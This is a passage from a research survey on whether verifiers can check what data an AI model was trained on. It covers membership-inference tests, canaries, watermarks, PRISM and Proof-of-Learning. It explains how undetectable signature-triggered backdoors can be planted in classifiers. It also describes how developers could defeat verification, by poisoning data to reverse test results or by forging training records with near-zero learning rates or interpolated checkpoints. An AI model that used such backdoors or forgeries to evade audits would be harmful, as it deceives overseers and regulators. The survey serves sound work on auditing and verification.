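A Verifier could search the weights for signs that the developer had hidden something in the model, instead of trying to reconstruct the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this search can fail even when the Verifier also has the training data.

A backdoor lets anyone with a secret key change a model's answer by slightly altering the input. In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company could then sell applicants a small change to their application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount they ask for, that guarantees approval. The model would behave normally whenever the bank tested it on ordinary applications.

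One of their constructions works on any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only send inputs to the original and altered models cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. This guarantee does not cover an inspector who can read the weights.

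Their stronger result covers such an inspector, but only for certain simple models. One uses "random Fourier features", passing the input through randomly chosen wave functions and learning only how to combine the results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random units. The trainer uses the agreed data and follows the agreed algorithm, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. No efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even given the weights, the data and the random numbers.

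The proofs assume that some mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. For the Fourier model, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which involves finding a hidden direction in noisy data and is at least as hard as some well-studied problems about lattices. For the network, the problem is detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. The proofs also assume that the trainer controls the random numbers used in training. To remove that control, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the Verifier supply the numbers, or having several parties generate them together, and then requiring proof that the training used them.

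If its mathematical assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a general test that could take any set of weights and certify that they contain nothing hidden. A Verifier who wants that assurance has to check how the training was done, including where the random numbers came from. The theorem doesn't show that a developer could hide a novel in its training data. The trainer in the stronger construction uses exactly the data it declares, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted by tampering with the data would usually be detectable. The stronger result also doesn't cover large language models.

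### What the weights are evidence for

Different datasets can lead to the same weights, so no test of the weights alone can prove that the novel was left out. If one training run includes the novel and another does not, but both end with identical weights, any test of those weights will give the same result for both runs, and that result must be wrong or inconclusive for at least one of them.

The weights can still be strong evidence that a developer trained on a particular text. If a model reproduces page after page of the novel, some other collection of texts might have produced the same weights, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the developer had trained on that collection instead. Finding no trace of the novel is much weaker evidence that it was left out. How much weaker depends on how often a test would have found the novel if it had been included, which statistical tests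 on finished models try to measure.

Weights are also useful for other checks. If the Prover commits to them, the Verifier can confirm that the model on sale is the one it examined, and that a replayed training record ends at those weights.

Thudi and colleagues point out that even a genuine run on clean data leaves a gap, because a developer could use what it learned from an earlier run to find forging data and then actually train on that data. It might train on the novel first, identify other texts that produce nearly the same updates, and start again from the same random weights using only those texts. The developer could then truthfully say that the second run did not include the novel, but if the match were close enough, the second model would have learned what the first one learned from the novel.

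## Can tests on a finished model show that a dataset was not used?

Most statistical tests on finished models are forms of membership inference. Researchers designed them to detect use, and they miss most texts that a model was trained on only once.

### How membership inference works

Training makes a model better at predicting the text it trains on. Researchers measure this with the loss, which for a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The simplest test averages the loss over a text's tokens and classifies the text as training data if the average is below a threshold.

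But the loss is also low for text that is easy to predict, such as a legal disclaimer or a clichéd love scene. One refinement, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, often the bottom 20 per cent, because a model is less likely to predict those well through general skill. Another compares the loss with that of a reference model that did not train on the text, to account for how hard the text is to predict.

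Researchers need to report two rates for every such test. The detection rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unused texts that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

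### Why nobody can measure the false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues treat an accusation as a hypothesis test. They imagine a developer who has collected the novel and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The false positive rate is the probability that the test flags the novel when the developer has removed it. To measure that rate, someone would have to train many models without the novel, exactly as the developer would have trained them, and count how often the test flagged it. Researchers do this with small models. An outsider examining a commercial model has only that one model, and lacks the training data and money to train others.

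Researchers usually estimate a test's false positive rate by running it on text published after the developer stopped collecting data. If the test flags 1 per cent of recent novels, that rate may not apply to an older novel, because recent books mention different events and differ in style, which may affect the model's results. The rate is also an average over many books on one model, while the accusation concerns one book. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model that was not trained on the target text has a low loss on it half the time, depending on chance events in training, but always has a high loss on every other unseen text. Testing the other texts would suggest a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for the target is 50 per cent.

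Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces the difference in content, but it works only for texts published near that date. The developer may also have copied a particular website a year before its official cutoff.

An author could instead compare the published book with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne", and that a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, fan fiction and encyclopaedia articles about Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

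### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

Zhang and colleagues do accept three kinds of evidence, all of which avoid this problem because someone can at least estimate the chance of a false accusation without retraining the model.

A canary is a random string that an author hides in a text before publishing it, such as a nine-digit number in the code of a web page. She later checks how well the model predicts her number and where that ranks it among all the numbers she could have drawn. If the model never saw the page, her number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top *k* of *N* is at most *k/N*. For example, it would land in the top million out of a billion by luck at most once in a thousand times. This works only if nobody quotes the number elsewhere, so it should be meaningless.

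Watermarking software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or parts of words) and favours the green ones when writing or rewording text. A model trained on enough of this text becomes slightly more likely to use green tokens. In one example, a passage contained 28 green tokens where a human writer would have used about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 × 10^-14. Zhang and colleagues note that detection can work when only 5 per cent of the training text is watermarked. That is a small share for a large publisher, but the novel in the GPT-2 example made up only about 0.0015 per cent of the data.

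Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a passage word for word. If the tester tries few prompts and each could plausibly continue in a vast number of ways, an exact match is very unlikely to be luck. But the passage has to be long enough. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, to complete Wikipedia passages. It reproduced 10-token endings it had never trained on about 24 per cent as often as endings it had trained on.

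Cooper and colleagues therefore set their threshold by running the same prompts on comparable passages from outside the training data. With *N* such passages, the lowest false positive rate they can certify is 1/(*N* + 1). This guarantee holds only if the passages really are comparable, so the objection about recent novels applies here too.

None of these methods proves absence. A developer can remove a canary by stripping hidden text from web pages while keeping the articles, and it can reword a watermarked text. Extraction can fail even when the model has memorised a passage, because the probability of the model writing it can be too low for anyone ever to see it by asking. For books in Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability between 10^-27 and 10^-21 for a 50-token ending could be enough to indicate memorisation.

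### What a negative result is worth

Strictly, failing to extract a text is some evidence that it was absent from training if the test succeeds more often on used texts than on unused ones, although Cooper and colleagues say it is not evidence. The test's false positive and false negative rates determine how strong the evidence is.

Suppose the Verifier thinks a developer is equally likely to have used the novel or not, and has a test with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. In 1,000 such cases, 500 developers used the novel and 500 did not. The test gives a negative result for 475 of the 500 that did not. If it detects 30 per cent of real uses, it also gives a negative result for 350 of the 500 that did. Of the 825 negative results, 475 are correct, so a negative result raises the probability of non-use from 50 per cent to only about 58 per cent. If the test detects 99 per cent of real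 uses, it misses only 5 of the 500, and a negative result raises the probability to 475/480, or about 99 per cent.

With a prior of 50 per cent, the general formula is

P(not used | negative) = (1 − f) / [(1 − f) + (1 − d)]

where *f* is the false positive rate and *d* the detection rate. Reducing false accusations barely helps. With a detection rate of 30 per cent and no false positives at all, a negative result would still only raise the probability to 59 per cent. The same weak test is much more useful to an accuser, since a positive result at the original 5 per cent rate raises the probability of use to 86 per cent.

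Repeating a weak test could make up for this if the results were independent. About fifteen negative results at the 30 per cent detection rate would then be enough to reach 99 per cent. But most of these tests use the same probabilities from the same model, so when one misses a text, the others often will too.

### How often do tests detect real use?

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement so far. The team used a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion weights, because the Allen Institute for AI, which developed it, publishes the training data and their order. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, picked one document from each pair at random to add to the data, and reran the final stage of training, which covers 50 billion tokens. The institute's original run used the same data in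 the same order apart from these insertions, so it provided the comparison that Zhang and colleagues say an outsider lacks.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. One document from each pair was inserted into the training data once. Training on a document made each of its tokens about 2 per cent more probable on average, relative to its partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs. But the gains varied so much that, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the test identified only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. Without a reference model, no test identified more than 1.6 per cent.

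Some of this variation came from related texts. Training on some research papers also made the papers that Banaei and colleagues had left out easier for the model to predict. This shift was nearly twice as large as the average effect of training on a particular paper. A developer that excluded one paper but trained on related ones could easily look as if it had used the excluded paper.

Repetition makes detection much easier, as the measured rates in the table show. The last column gives the result of the formula above, again starting from 50 per cent.

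| What the model trained on | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Probability of non-use after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| A document, once | 3.8% | 51% |
| A document, once, with a score adjusted for noise | 8.8% | 52% |
| A forum post, once, with a threshold set for forum posts | 52% | 67% |
| A research paper, four times | 41% | 63% |
| A research paper, eight times | 79% | 83% |

Each figure for repeated papers rests on only about 100 pairs. All the figures in the table also use the original run as a reference, which no outsider would have for a commercial model. The insertions all came in the last stage of training, and documents inserted during the first 4,000 updates of that stage had lost at least 79 per cent of their initial effect by its end. Banaei and colleagues did not test documents from the earlier stage of 4 trillion tokens, and the effects of those documents would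 have far more time to fade.

Collections are easier to detect than single documents, because the random variation averages out. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the set, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. With only an earlier public checkpoint as the reference, it needed 87 pairs for the same result. A novelist could treat her chapters as a collection, but she would also need matching chapters that she knew the developer had not used. Using unpublished drafts would raise the Leo Osborne problem again.

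Single sentences from novels are even harder to detect. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exactly how often 747 sentences from six novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*, appeared in the training data of two families of open models. He then checked whether a sentence was easier to predict for the family whose training data contained it more often. Within each book, this relation explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. The loss test did much better on famous lines, with an AUC of 0.83 compared with 0.60 for ordinary sentences. But he had only twelve of those lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies each, and they were famous in both collections, so he could not separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of fame.

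### PRISM, a test designed to show exclusion

All the tests above look for signs that a dataset was used. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) proposes PRISM, which looks for positive evidence that a model did not train on a dataset. PRISM relies on ranking documents by how hard they are for a model to predict. Two models that have never seen the documents tend to produce similar rankings. Training on the documents makes the hard ones easier to predict, which changes the ranking.

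The Verifier needs three models. The target is the model under examination. The reference is an open model that did not train on the documents, for instance because it came out before they were published. The Verifier makes the third, the distilled reference, by training a copy of the reference on the documents while teaching it to imitate the target's predictions. This third model approximates what the target would be like if it had trained on the documents. The Verifier does not need the target's weights, but it needs the probabilities the target gives to every possible next token, which only some commercial services provide.

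Each model then scores every document. For each token, the score compares the log probability that the model gave it with what the model would expect on average at that point:

z = (log p − μ) / σ

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log probability over the model's own predictions for that position. Averaging *z* over the lowest-scoring tokens gives the document's score, known as Min-K%++. The Verifier ranks the documents by score and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, between pairs of models. It is 1 if two models rank the documents identically and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The test statistic is

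Δ = ρ(reference, target) − ρ(distilled reference, target)

If Δ is clearly above zero, the target behaves more like the model that has not seen the documents. The null hypothesis is that Δ is zero or less. To test it, the program resamples the documents at random 10,000 times and recalculates Δ each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the results are zero or below, Shetty and colleagues reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the target did not train on the dataset.

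They tried this on eight datasets of 359 to 990 short documents each, including medical abstracts, Enron emails, court documents and Reddit posts. They tested four models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. None had been trained on the documents. To check whether the test would wrongly clear a model that had been, they also trained the smallest one further on 6 billion new tokens plus half of the documents.

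| Case | PRISM concluded "not used" |
|---|---|
| Four original models, documents they had not seen | 32 of 32, all correct |
| Retrained model, documents kept out of the retraining | 7 of 8, all correct |
| Retrained model, documents it had trained on | 0 of 8 |
| The same, four datasets, with a reference of 70 million weights | 3 of 4, all wrong |
| The same, four datasets, with a reference of 160 million weights | 3 of 4, all wrong |

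The first three rows are encouraging, but eight trials are too few to show that the error rate is low. Even if the trials were independent, zero wrong clearances in eight would be consistent with a true rate as high as 31 per cent. At that rate, a clearance from PRISM would raise the probability that the dataset was not used from 50 per cent to about 76 per cent.

The 5 per cent threshold does not cap this error either. It limits the chance of mistaking a Δ of zero for a positive one, but a model that has trained on the documents can have a positive Δ. This happened with five of the eight datasets used to retrain the small model. For the research papers, the two correlations were 0.447 and 0.393, and only the small sample kept the difference from being statistically significant. With four times as many papers and the same difference, the test would have wrongly cleared the model.

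The last two rows of the table are the most worrying for practical use. In both, the reference was smaller than the target, and PRISM wrongly cleared the model in six of eight trials. Shetty and colleagues also used smaller references for their larger targets, but none of those targets had trained on the documents. A Verifier examining one of the most advanced models would nearly always have a smaller reference. If the Prover could choose the reference, it could pick one that made clearance more likely.

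Shetty and colleagues did not test PRISM against a Prover that was hiding its use of the data. They also say that it cannot handle a dataset that the developer used only in part, so a developer could cheat by training on part of the dataset. The method could conceivably work for a recent novel, since 100,000 words would make at least 500 passages of the length they used. An old novel is harder, because every capable open model may already have been trained on it. The Verifier must also have the documents, so PRISM cannot support a claim that a model was trained on no exploit code from any source.

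### Training data that misleads the test

The detection rates above come from experiments in which nobody had arranged the data to fool the test. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an honest developer collects web text that an outsider planted to fool the test.

They define membership by neighbourhood, so that near-copies in the training data D count as well:

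x is a member of D if some x′ in D has d(x, x′) ≤ r

The distance *d* could be based on shared runs of words, the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, or similarity of meaning, and *r* is the agreed limit. Under the wider definition, flagging a second edition does not by itself count as a test failure.

It does not make the tests reliable, because the texts that count as neighbours under any of these definitions are not quite the same as the texts that move the test's score. An attacker can therefore replace some training texts with others that leave the correct answer unchanged but reverse the test's result. Mangaokar and colleagues prove that if the attacker can closely match the effect on the score, a test that does better on ordinary data must do worse on poisoned data.

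They fine-tuned Pythia models on 100,000 ordinary texts and 500 target texts. With neighbours defined as texts that share a run of seven tokens, the AUC of a test that used a reference model fell from 0.647 to 0.089 on one dataset, so the test usually ranked unused texts above used ones. A method that combines evidence over a whole dataset also failed. For data the model had trained on, the method's p-value (the chance of evidence at least this strong if the model had not used the data) rose from 0.007 to 0.999. They did not test models trained from scratch on poisoned data.

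False negatives matter most to a Verifier checking a claim of exclusion, and replacing a single text was enough to produce one. A dishonest Prover controls the whole dataset, so it would not need to plant anything on the web. A detection rate measured on honest training runs therefore does not apply to a Prover that knows which test the Verifier will use. If concealment cut the detection rate from 99 per cent to 30 per cent, a negative result would again leave the probability of non-use at 58 per cent, but the Verifier would still believe it was 99 per cent.

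### What the order of training reveals

One kind of statistical test avoids the false positive problem without planting anything in the data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that models memorize recent training data better than older data. The test measures the probability that a second model assigns to each of the first model's training examples, then checks whether the probabilities rise with the example's position in the first model's training.

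If the first developer shuffled its data at random and the second model has no connection with that run, the order of the data can be related to the second model's probabilities only by chance. The shuffle provides randomness, as the random number does in a canary, so the false positive rate follows from a known formula, whatever the data contain. Correlations from a real connection are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but become unmistakable over enough examples.

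Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the chance of such a strong correlation arising by luck was at most about one in 100 million. They also found an apparent error in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model. Its developers had described it as trained on a version of the dataset with duplicates removed, but its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10^-60.

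A Verifier could use this method to catch a Prover that claims to have started from random weights but built on someone else's model, and therefore on the data used to train it. The Verifier could also check that a declared dataset went into the model in the declared order. The method would not reveal an undeclared novel, because the novel would add only a quarter of a batch, which would hardly change a trend across millions of examples.

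Finding no correlation does not prove that two models are unrelated. The test did not clearly detect three of the fine-tuned models after changes that made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. Long further training also weakens the signal. After one OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the test needed 256 million tokens of queries to find the order of the model's first pass through the data.

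The test also requires the ordered list of training examples, which few commercial developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only one part of the data, such as its Wikipedia articles. That would be enough to establish where a model came from, but the rest of the training data would remain private and unchecked.

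## Can a record of training prove that the run took place as claimed?

Tests on a finished model miss most texts that the model saw only once, so a Verifier might ask for evidence from the run itself. A developer can save checkpoints during training and record which data was used between them, which someone who has only the finished weights can't do. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) bases a verification scheme on this difference.

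Training records were proposed for two uses. If a thief copies a company's model and claims to have made it, a court could ask both sides for their training records. A company that pays others to do part of a run on their computers could also use the records to check that they did the work rather than returning made-up weights. In both cases the liar has skipped the training, whereas a developer that hides its use of the novel has done the training and is lying about the data.

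### What the Prover records

The Prover saves a checkpoint every *k* updates. For each update, it records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. It encrypts the record so that only the Verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it so that a thief cannot copy it and claim to have made it first. The hashes commit the Prover to its data, which can stay private until the Verifier asks for part of it.

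Checkpoints take up a lot of space. Each GPT-2 checkpoint is about 0.5 gigabytes, so the 18 from that run total about 9 gigabytes. Saving one after every update would require about 9 terabytes. Hashes of the checkpoints would take almost no space, but Jia and colleagues could not use them because replayed weights differ slightly from the originals and their hashes would not match.

### Which segments the Verifier replays

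The Verifier first checks the starting weights. If the Prover says they were random, the Verifier uses a statistical test to compare the values in each layer with the distribution the Prover says it drew them from. Jia and colleagues found the test sensitive enough that ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, failed it after an average of seven training updates.

If the Prover started from an earlier model, it must also supply a valid record for that model, and so on back to random weights. Each extra record gives an honest Prover another chance to fail. If each of an honest Prover's records passes 99 per cent of the time, all ten records in a chain will pass about 90 per cent of the time.

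For each epoch (one pass through the training data), the Verifier then measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints. It replays the *Q* segments with the largest moves and measures the distance between each result and the next checkpoint in the record. If any distance is greater than a tolerance δ, it rejects the record.

In the experiments, each epoch had 390 updates. With a checkpoint at every update, replaying five per epoch repeats about 1.3 per cent of the original training. Jia and colleagues chose to replay the largest updates because updates in honest training tend to be small, while a thief who joins a fake history to a stolen model has to include a large one somewhere.

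### How close a replay can get

Hardware noise builds up over a run because each replayed update starts from weights that are already slightly off. Jia and colleagues measured this by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or 78,000 updates. They divided each error by the distance between two models trained independently with the same design and data but different starting weights and batch order. A score of 1 means the replay ended no closer to the original than an independently trained model would.

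| What they replayed | Largest error, as a share of the distance between unrelated models |
|---|---|
| Single updates, each from the recorded weights | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with deterministic settings | 0.569 |

The replays of the whole run used the same starting weights, data order and settings as the original, but ended up almost as far from its final weights as an unrelated model. A Verifier therefore cannot rerun everything from the start and compare the final weights. It has to replay short segments, starting each one from the Prover's recorded weights. The tolerance must be larger than the largest honest error and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Longer segments save storage but force the Verifier to accept larger errors.

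Deterministic settings make the software use methods that always give the same result on the same machine, where such methods exist. In this experiment they cut the error by about 40 per cent, but they slowed training and reduced the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the error for the larger ResNet-50.

Srivastava and colleagues (2024) have worked on controlling hardware noise directly. If the Prover's and Verifier's machines always gave identical weights, the Verifier could set the tolerance to zero and the Prover could store hashes instead of full checkpoints.

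### Why a forgery was supposed to cost as much as training

A thief with the finished weights needs a believable path to them from a random start. One approach is to work backwards. Training moves the weights from W₍ₜ₋₁₎ to Wₜ by

Wₜ = W₍ₜ₋₁₎ − η∇L(W₍ₜ₋₁₎)

where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. To undo the update, the thief has to find W₍ₜ₋₁₎, which appears twice, once inside the gradient. Even checking a single guess means computing a gradient, which is the main work in a training update. Undoing 78,000 updates should therefore cost at least as much as making them.

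The thief could try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps backwards, but in tests on a small digit classifier the errors soon became too large to pass verification. When Jia and colleagues worked back through 50 updates on the larger image classifiers, the weights they reached did not look random enough to be a starting point. Their argument about how much work this takes is a conjecture, and it applies only to this way of working backwards.

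The thief could also train a new model briefly, jump to the stolen weights, and finish with a little genuine training. The jump, the only false update, was about as large as the distance between unrelated models, so a verifier who replayed the largest update in each epoch would catch it. Replaying one random update per epoch would give only a 1 in 390 chance of catching it.

Jia and colleagues noticed that a forger who knew *Q* could evade this check by making *Q* genuine updates with a very large learning rate. The Verifier would then replay those updates and miss the false ones. They suggested replaying more updates, also replaying some chosen at random, or checking whether the model's accuracy suddenly dropped.

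### Forged records that cost almost nothing

Rui Zhang, Jian Liu and colleagues published a successful attack in 2022. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The forger creates a series of checkpoints leading from random weights to the stolen ones, spaced so closely that each gap is smaller than the tolerance. The forger then alters the training images until training on them hardly changes the model. When the Verifier replays a segment, the weights stay near the first checkpoint, which is close enough to the second to pass.

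The attack worked on CIFAR-100, a similar image collection with 100 categories, with a checkpoint every 100 updates and a tolerance of 0.1 on the scale in the table above. Fang and colleagues object that the Verifier, not the forger, should choose the interval between checkpoints. The attack stopped working when they used a checkpoint every 10 updates and a tolerance of 0.01.

Fang and colleagues, who included all seven people behind the original scheme, then found a simpler attack that does not depend on those choices. The forger records a learning rate close to zero instead of altering images, so training on any data leaves the weights almost unchanged. Suppose the forger divides a straight line from the starting weights to the final weights into 78,000 steps. If the line is about as long as the distance between unrelated models, each step covers 0.0013 per cent of that distance. Fang and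 colleagues set the tolerance at 0.8 per cent, about 600 times larger. Their forgeries passed even when the Verifier replayed every update.

They compared the computation required by counting forward passes, each of which runs the model once on a batch. The number of rounds in which the forger alters the images is *n*. The last column is for a checkpoint every 100 updates and *n* = 1, the minimum.

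| Method | Forward passes per segment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 3*k* | 300 |
| Altered images | at least (43*n* + 1)*k* | 4,400 |
| Altered images, faster version | 43*n* + 1 | 44 |
| Near-zero learning rate | at most 1 | 1 |

On these figures, altering images saves work only if the forged record is much shorter than the real one or the forger uses the faster version with few rounds. At seven rounds, even the faster version takes slightly more computation per segment than honest training. Forging with a near-zero learning rate requires no training, only enough arithmetic to fill in the line.

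Fang and colleagues also carried out the attack that Jia and colleagues had foreseen. In each epoch they made five genuine updates with a high learning rate and filled in the rest by linear interpolation. A Verifier that replayed the five largest updates always chose the genuine ones. With a checkpoint at every update, the forgery required about 1.04 forward passes per update, compared with 3 for honest training. They tested both attacks on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100.

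### Why better settings do not make the scheme secure

A fixed tolerance is too generous to very small updates. Fang and colleagues propose one that shrinks with the update:

‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the move in the record, g′ is the move in the replay, and the bars mean length. A near-zero learning rate makes g′ tiny, which makes the permitted difference tiny too, so the recorded move exceeds it. This rule stopped every attack known at the time.

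Checking a training record by replaying some of its updates has not been proven secure. Fang and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, each update has a smallest tolerance for differences between the record and the replay that still accepts a chosen share of honest replays. Nobody knows how to calculate this tolerance, because the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training. Choosing which updates to replay is also an unsolved problem. Replaying only some of them is safe if the Verifier's selection is certain to include a false update whenever the record contains one, but selecting the largest updates does not guarantee that.

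A thief might be able to use the finished weights to find a genuine sequence of updates that leads to the same place with less computation than the original training. No theory of how large models learn rules this out, but Fang and colleagues tried to find such a sequence and failed. When they trained ResNet-20 repeatedly from different starts, the finished models were about 71 units apart, though each was only about 55 units from zero. From a new start, no single training image moved the weights closer to the target model, so reordering the images was unlikely to help. The successful forgeries all exploited the Verifier's checks and contained no genuine sequence of updates.

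### What newer work repairs

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that the attacks on replay still had no accepted fix. They look for a property shared by all forgeries that take little computation. In an honest run the data determine how the weights move, whereas a forger either steers the weights towards the stolen model or has no real data that would produce the recorded path. A forged record's checkpoints should therefore carry less information about real data.

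To test for this, the Verifier tries to recover useful training images from the checkpoints. It starts from one of the Prover's checkpoints, trains on a small set of synthetic images, and adjusts the images until the resulting model is close to a later checkpoint. It then trains three new models on those images alone and measures their accuracy on real ones. If several parties claim the same model, the Verifier accepts the claim whose record gives the highest accuracy.

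Chang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three classifiers, the largest being ResNet34. They compared each honest record with seven forgeries, including one with a near-zero learning rate. With the largest synthetic sets (500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100), the honest record's accuracy was 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery across all six combinations of classifier and dataset. Smaller sets were unreliable, and with 100 images and the simplest classifier on CIFAR-10, the honest record scored only 0.54 times as high as the best forgery.

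This is an improvement for ownership disputes, because it catches the near-zero learning rate without a noise tolerance and lets the owner keep its data private. Chang and colleagues leave a strict security proof and large language models to future work. The method is less useful to a regulator, who usually has one Prover's record and no rival record to compare it with. A few hundred synthetic examples might show what kind of data shaped the model, but they cannot settle whether a particular book was in the data, because the Verifier never sees the actual documents.

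### Proving effort and proving exclusion

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, the 2023 proposal for a public data trust, relied on Proof-of-Learning to check a developer's claim that it had trained only on the trust's data. The trust would test whether the starting weights were random, then replay selected segments of the training run using its own data. The proposal acknowledged that no method of selecting segments had a formal security guarantee, that the replays would need a lot of compute, and that developers might not want to hand over their checkpoints.

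Under the original checks, a developer could defeat this plan with the near-zero learning rate. It would train on books it had scraped, fabricate checkpoints along a straight line from random weights to the finished model, and list the trust's documents as the training data. The documents would pass because any data would. An inspector who read the settings might question such a low learning rate, but the replay procedure does not check it.

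The tolerance that shrinks with the update would stop this trick, but a record that proves the developer's effort would still not prove that it excluded particular data. Jia and colleagues count a false record as a successful attack only if producing it takes less computation than training. They call a record that takes as much an "honest spoof", since a thief gains nothing by doing as much work as the owner did. But a developer hiding its use of a novel has already trained the model and may be willing to do more computation to conceal what it used, so it may forge a record even if doing so takes as much computation as training.

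Replaying the largest moves is also a poor way to find a small addition. Suppose the developer put the novel into a single batch of the GPT-2 run and declared other text in its place. Only one of the 18 segments would be false, and there is no reason to expect its move to be unusually large. A Verifier that replayed five segments chosen at random would have a 28 per cent chance of including it.

If the developer scattered the novel through the run, each segment would contain about seven altered batches, so any replay would include some of them. The Verifier would still have to distinguish these small substitutions from the noise of a thousand updates. Jia and colleagues did not test records with such small omissions.

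The data trust proposal also suggests catching undeclared data by comparing a model's performance with what scaling laws predict from the amount of data its developer borrowed. Scaling laws are measured relationships between performance, data and compute. The comparison might expose a developer that added a large private collection, but adding a single novel would not visibly change the model's performance.

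Replaying all 18 segments would remove the risk of choosing the wrong ones to check, but noise would still be a problem, and the Verifier would have to repeat the whole run's computation. Choi and colleagues keep the replay but add checks on the training data.

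## How does Proof-of-Training-Data check a developer's account of its data?

Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. In this protocol, the Prover convinces the Verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. Unlike Proof-of-Learning, it must withstand any computationally feasible forgery, even one that takes more work than the training did. Such a protocol could also settle ownership disputes, because the size of the dataset shows how much work the training took.

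### The definition

Let D* be the data the Prover actually used, in order, M* the settings of the run, and W* the finished weights. The Prover also keeps some evidence of the computation, J*, called a witness. Here the witness is the series of checkpoints. V is the Verifier's procedure, which returns 1 to accept an account of the training and 0 to reject it. The protocol is valid if

Pr[V(D*, M*, J*, W*) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ₁

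Pr[V(D, M, J, W*) = 0] ≥ 1 − δ₂, for every feasible false account with D ≠ D*

where δ₁ and δ₂ are both far below one half. In words, the Verifier almost always accepts a true account and almost always rejects a false one, allowing for hardware noise and for random choices on both sides.

In their preprint, Choi and colleagues split this into two conditions:

- **Uniqueness:** the Prover can't find a second dataset that would lead to the same finished weights through honest training, even given a long time to search.
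- **Faithfulness:** if the Prover makes up checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced, the Verifier can detect it.

Uniqueness is impossible without rules about how to train, because a Prover could otherwise declare the finished weights as its starting point and report a run with no updates.

The definition is very strict, since changing one comma in one document makes D different from D*. Choi and colleagues accept that any check using much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a few altered items, and they concentrate on lies about a substantial fraction of the data. They also list more modest aims for particular Verifiers. For example, a regulator might ask only for a test that detects *kn* undeclared items from a forbidden source on top of *n* declared ones. If *k* were 1 per cent in the GPT-2 run, that test would have to detect 88 million undeclared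 tokens, the length of nearly 700 novels.

### A seed computed from the data

Forging works because the forger chooses substitute data after training, when it already knows the weights that the substitutes have to match. Choi and colleagues remove this advantage by computing the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The Prover chooses *r*, a 32-bit number, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. Public generators then turn *s* into the starting weights and the order of the data. A Verifier who has the data, or just the items' hashes, can recompute all of this and compare it with the record.

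Suppose the developer trains on a dataset that includes the novel, then deletes the novel from the list it shows the Verifier. The shorter list gives a different seed and therefore 124 million different starting weights, which don't match the first checkpoint. Replacing the novel with forged text also fails, because adding that text to the list changes the starting weights, the data order and every later checkpoint. The forger would need text that has the intended effect whatever the weights are, and Choi and colleagues know of no method for producing it.

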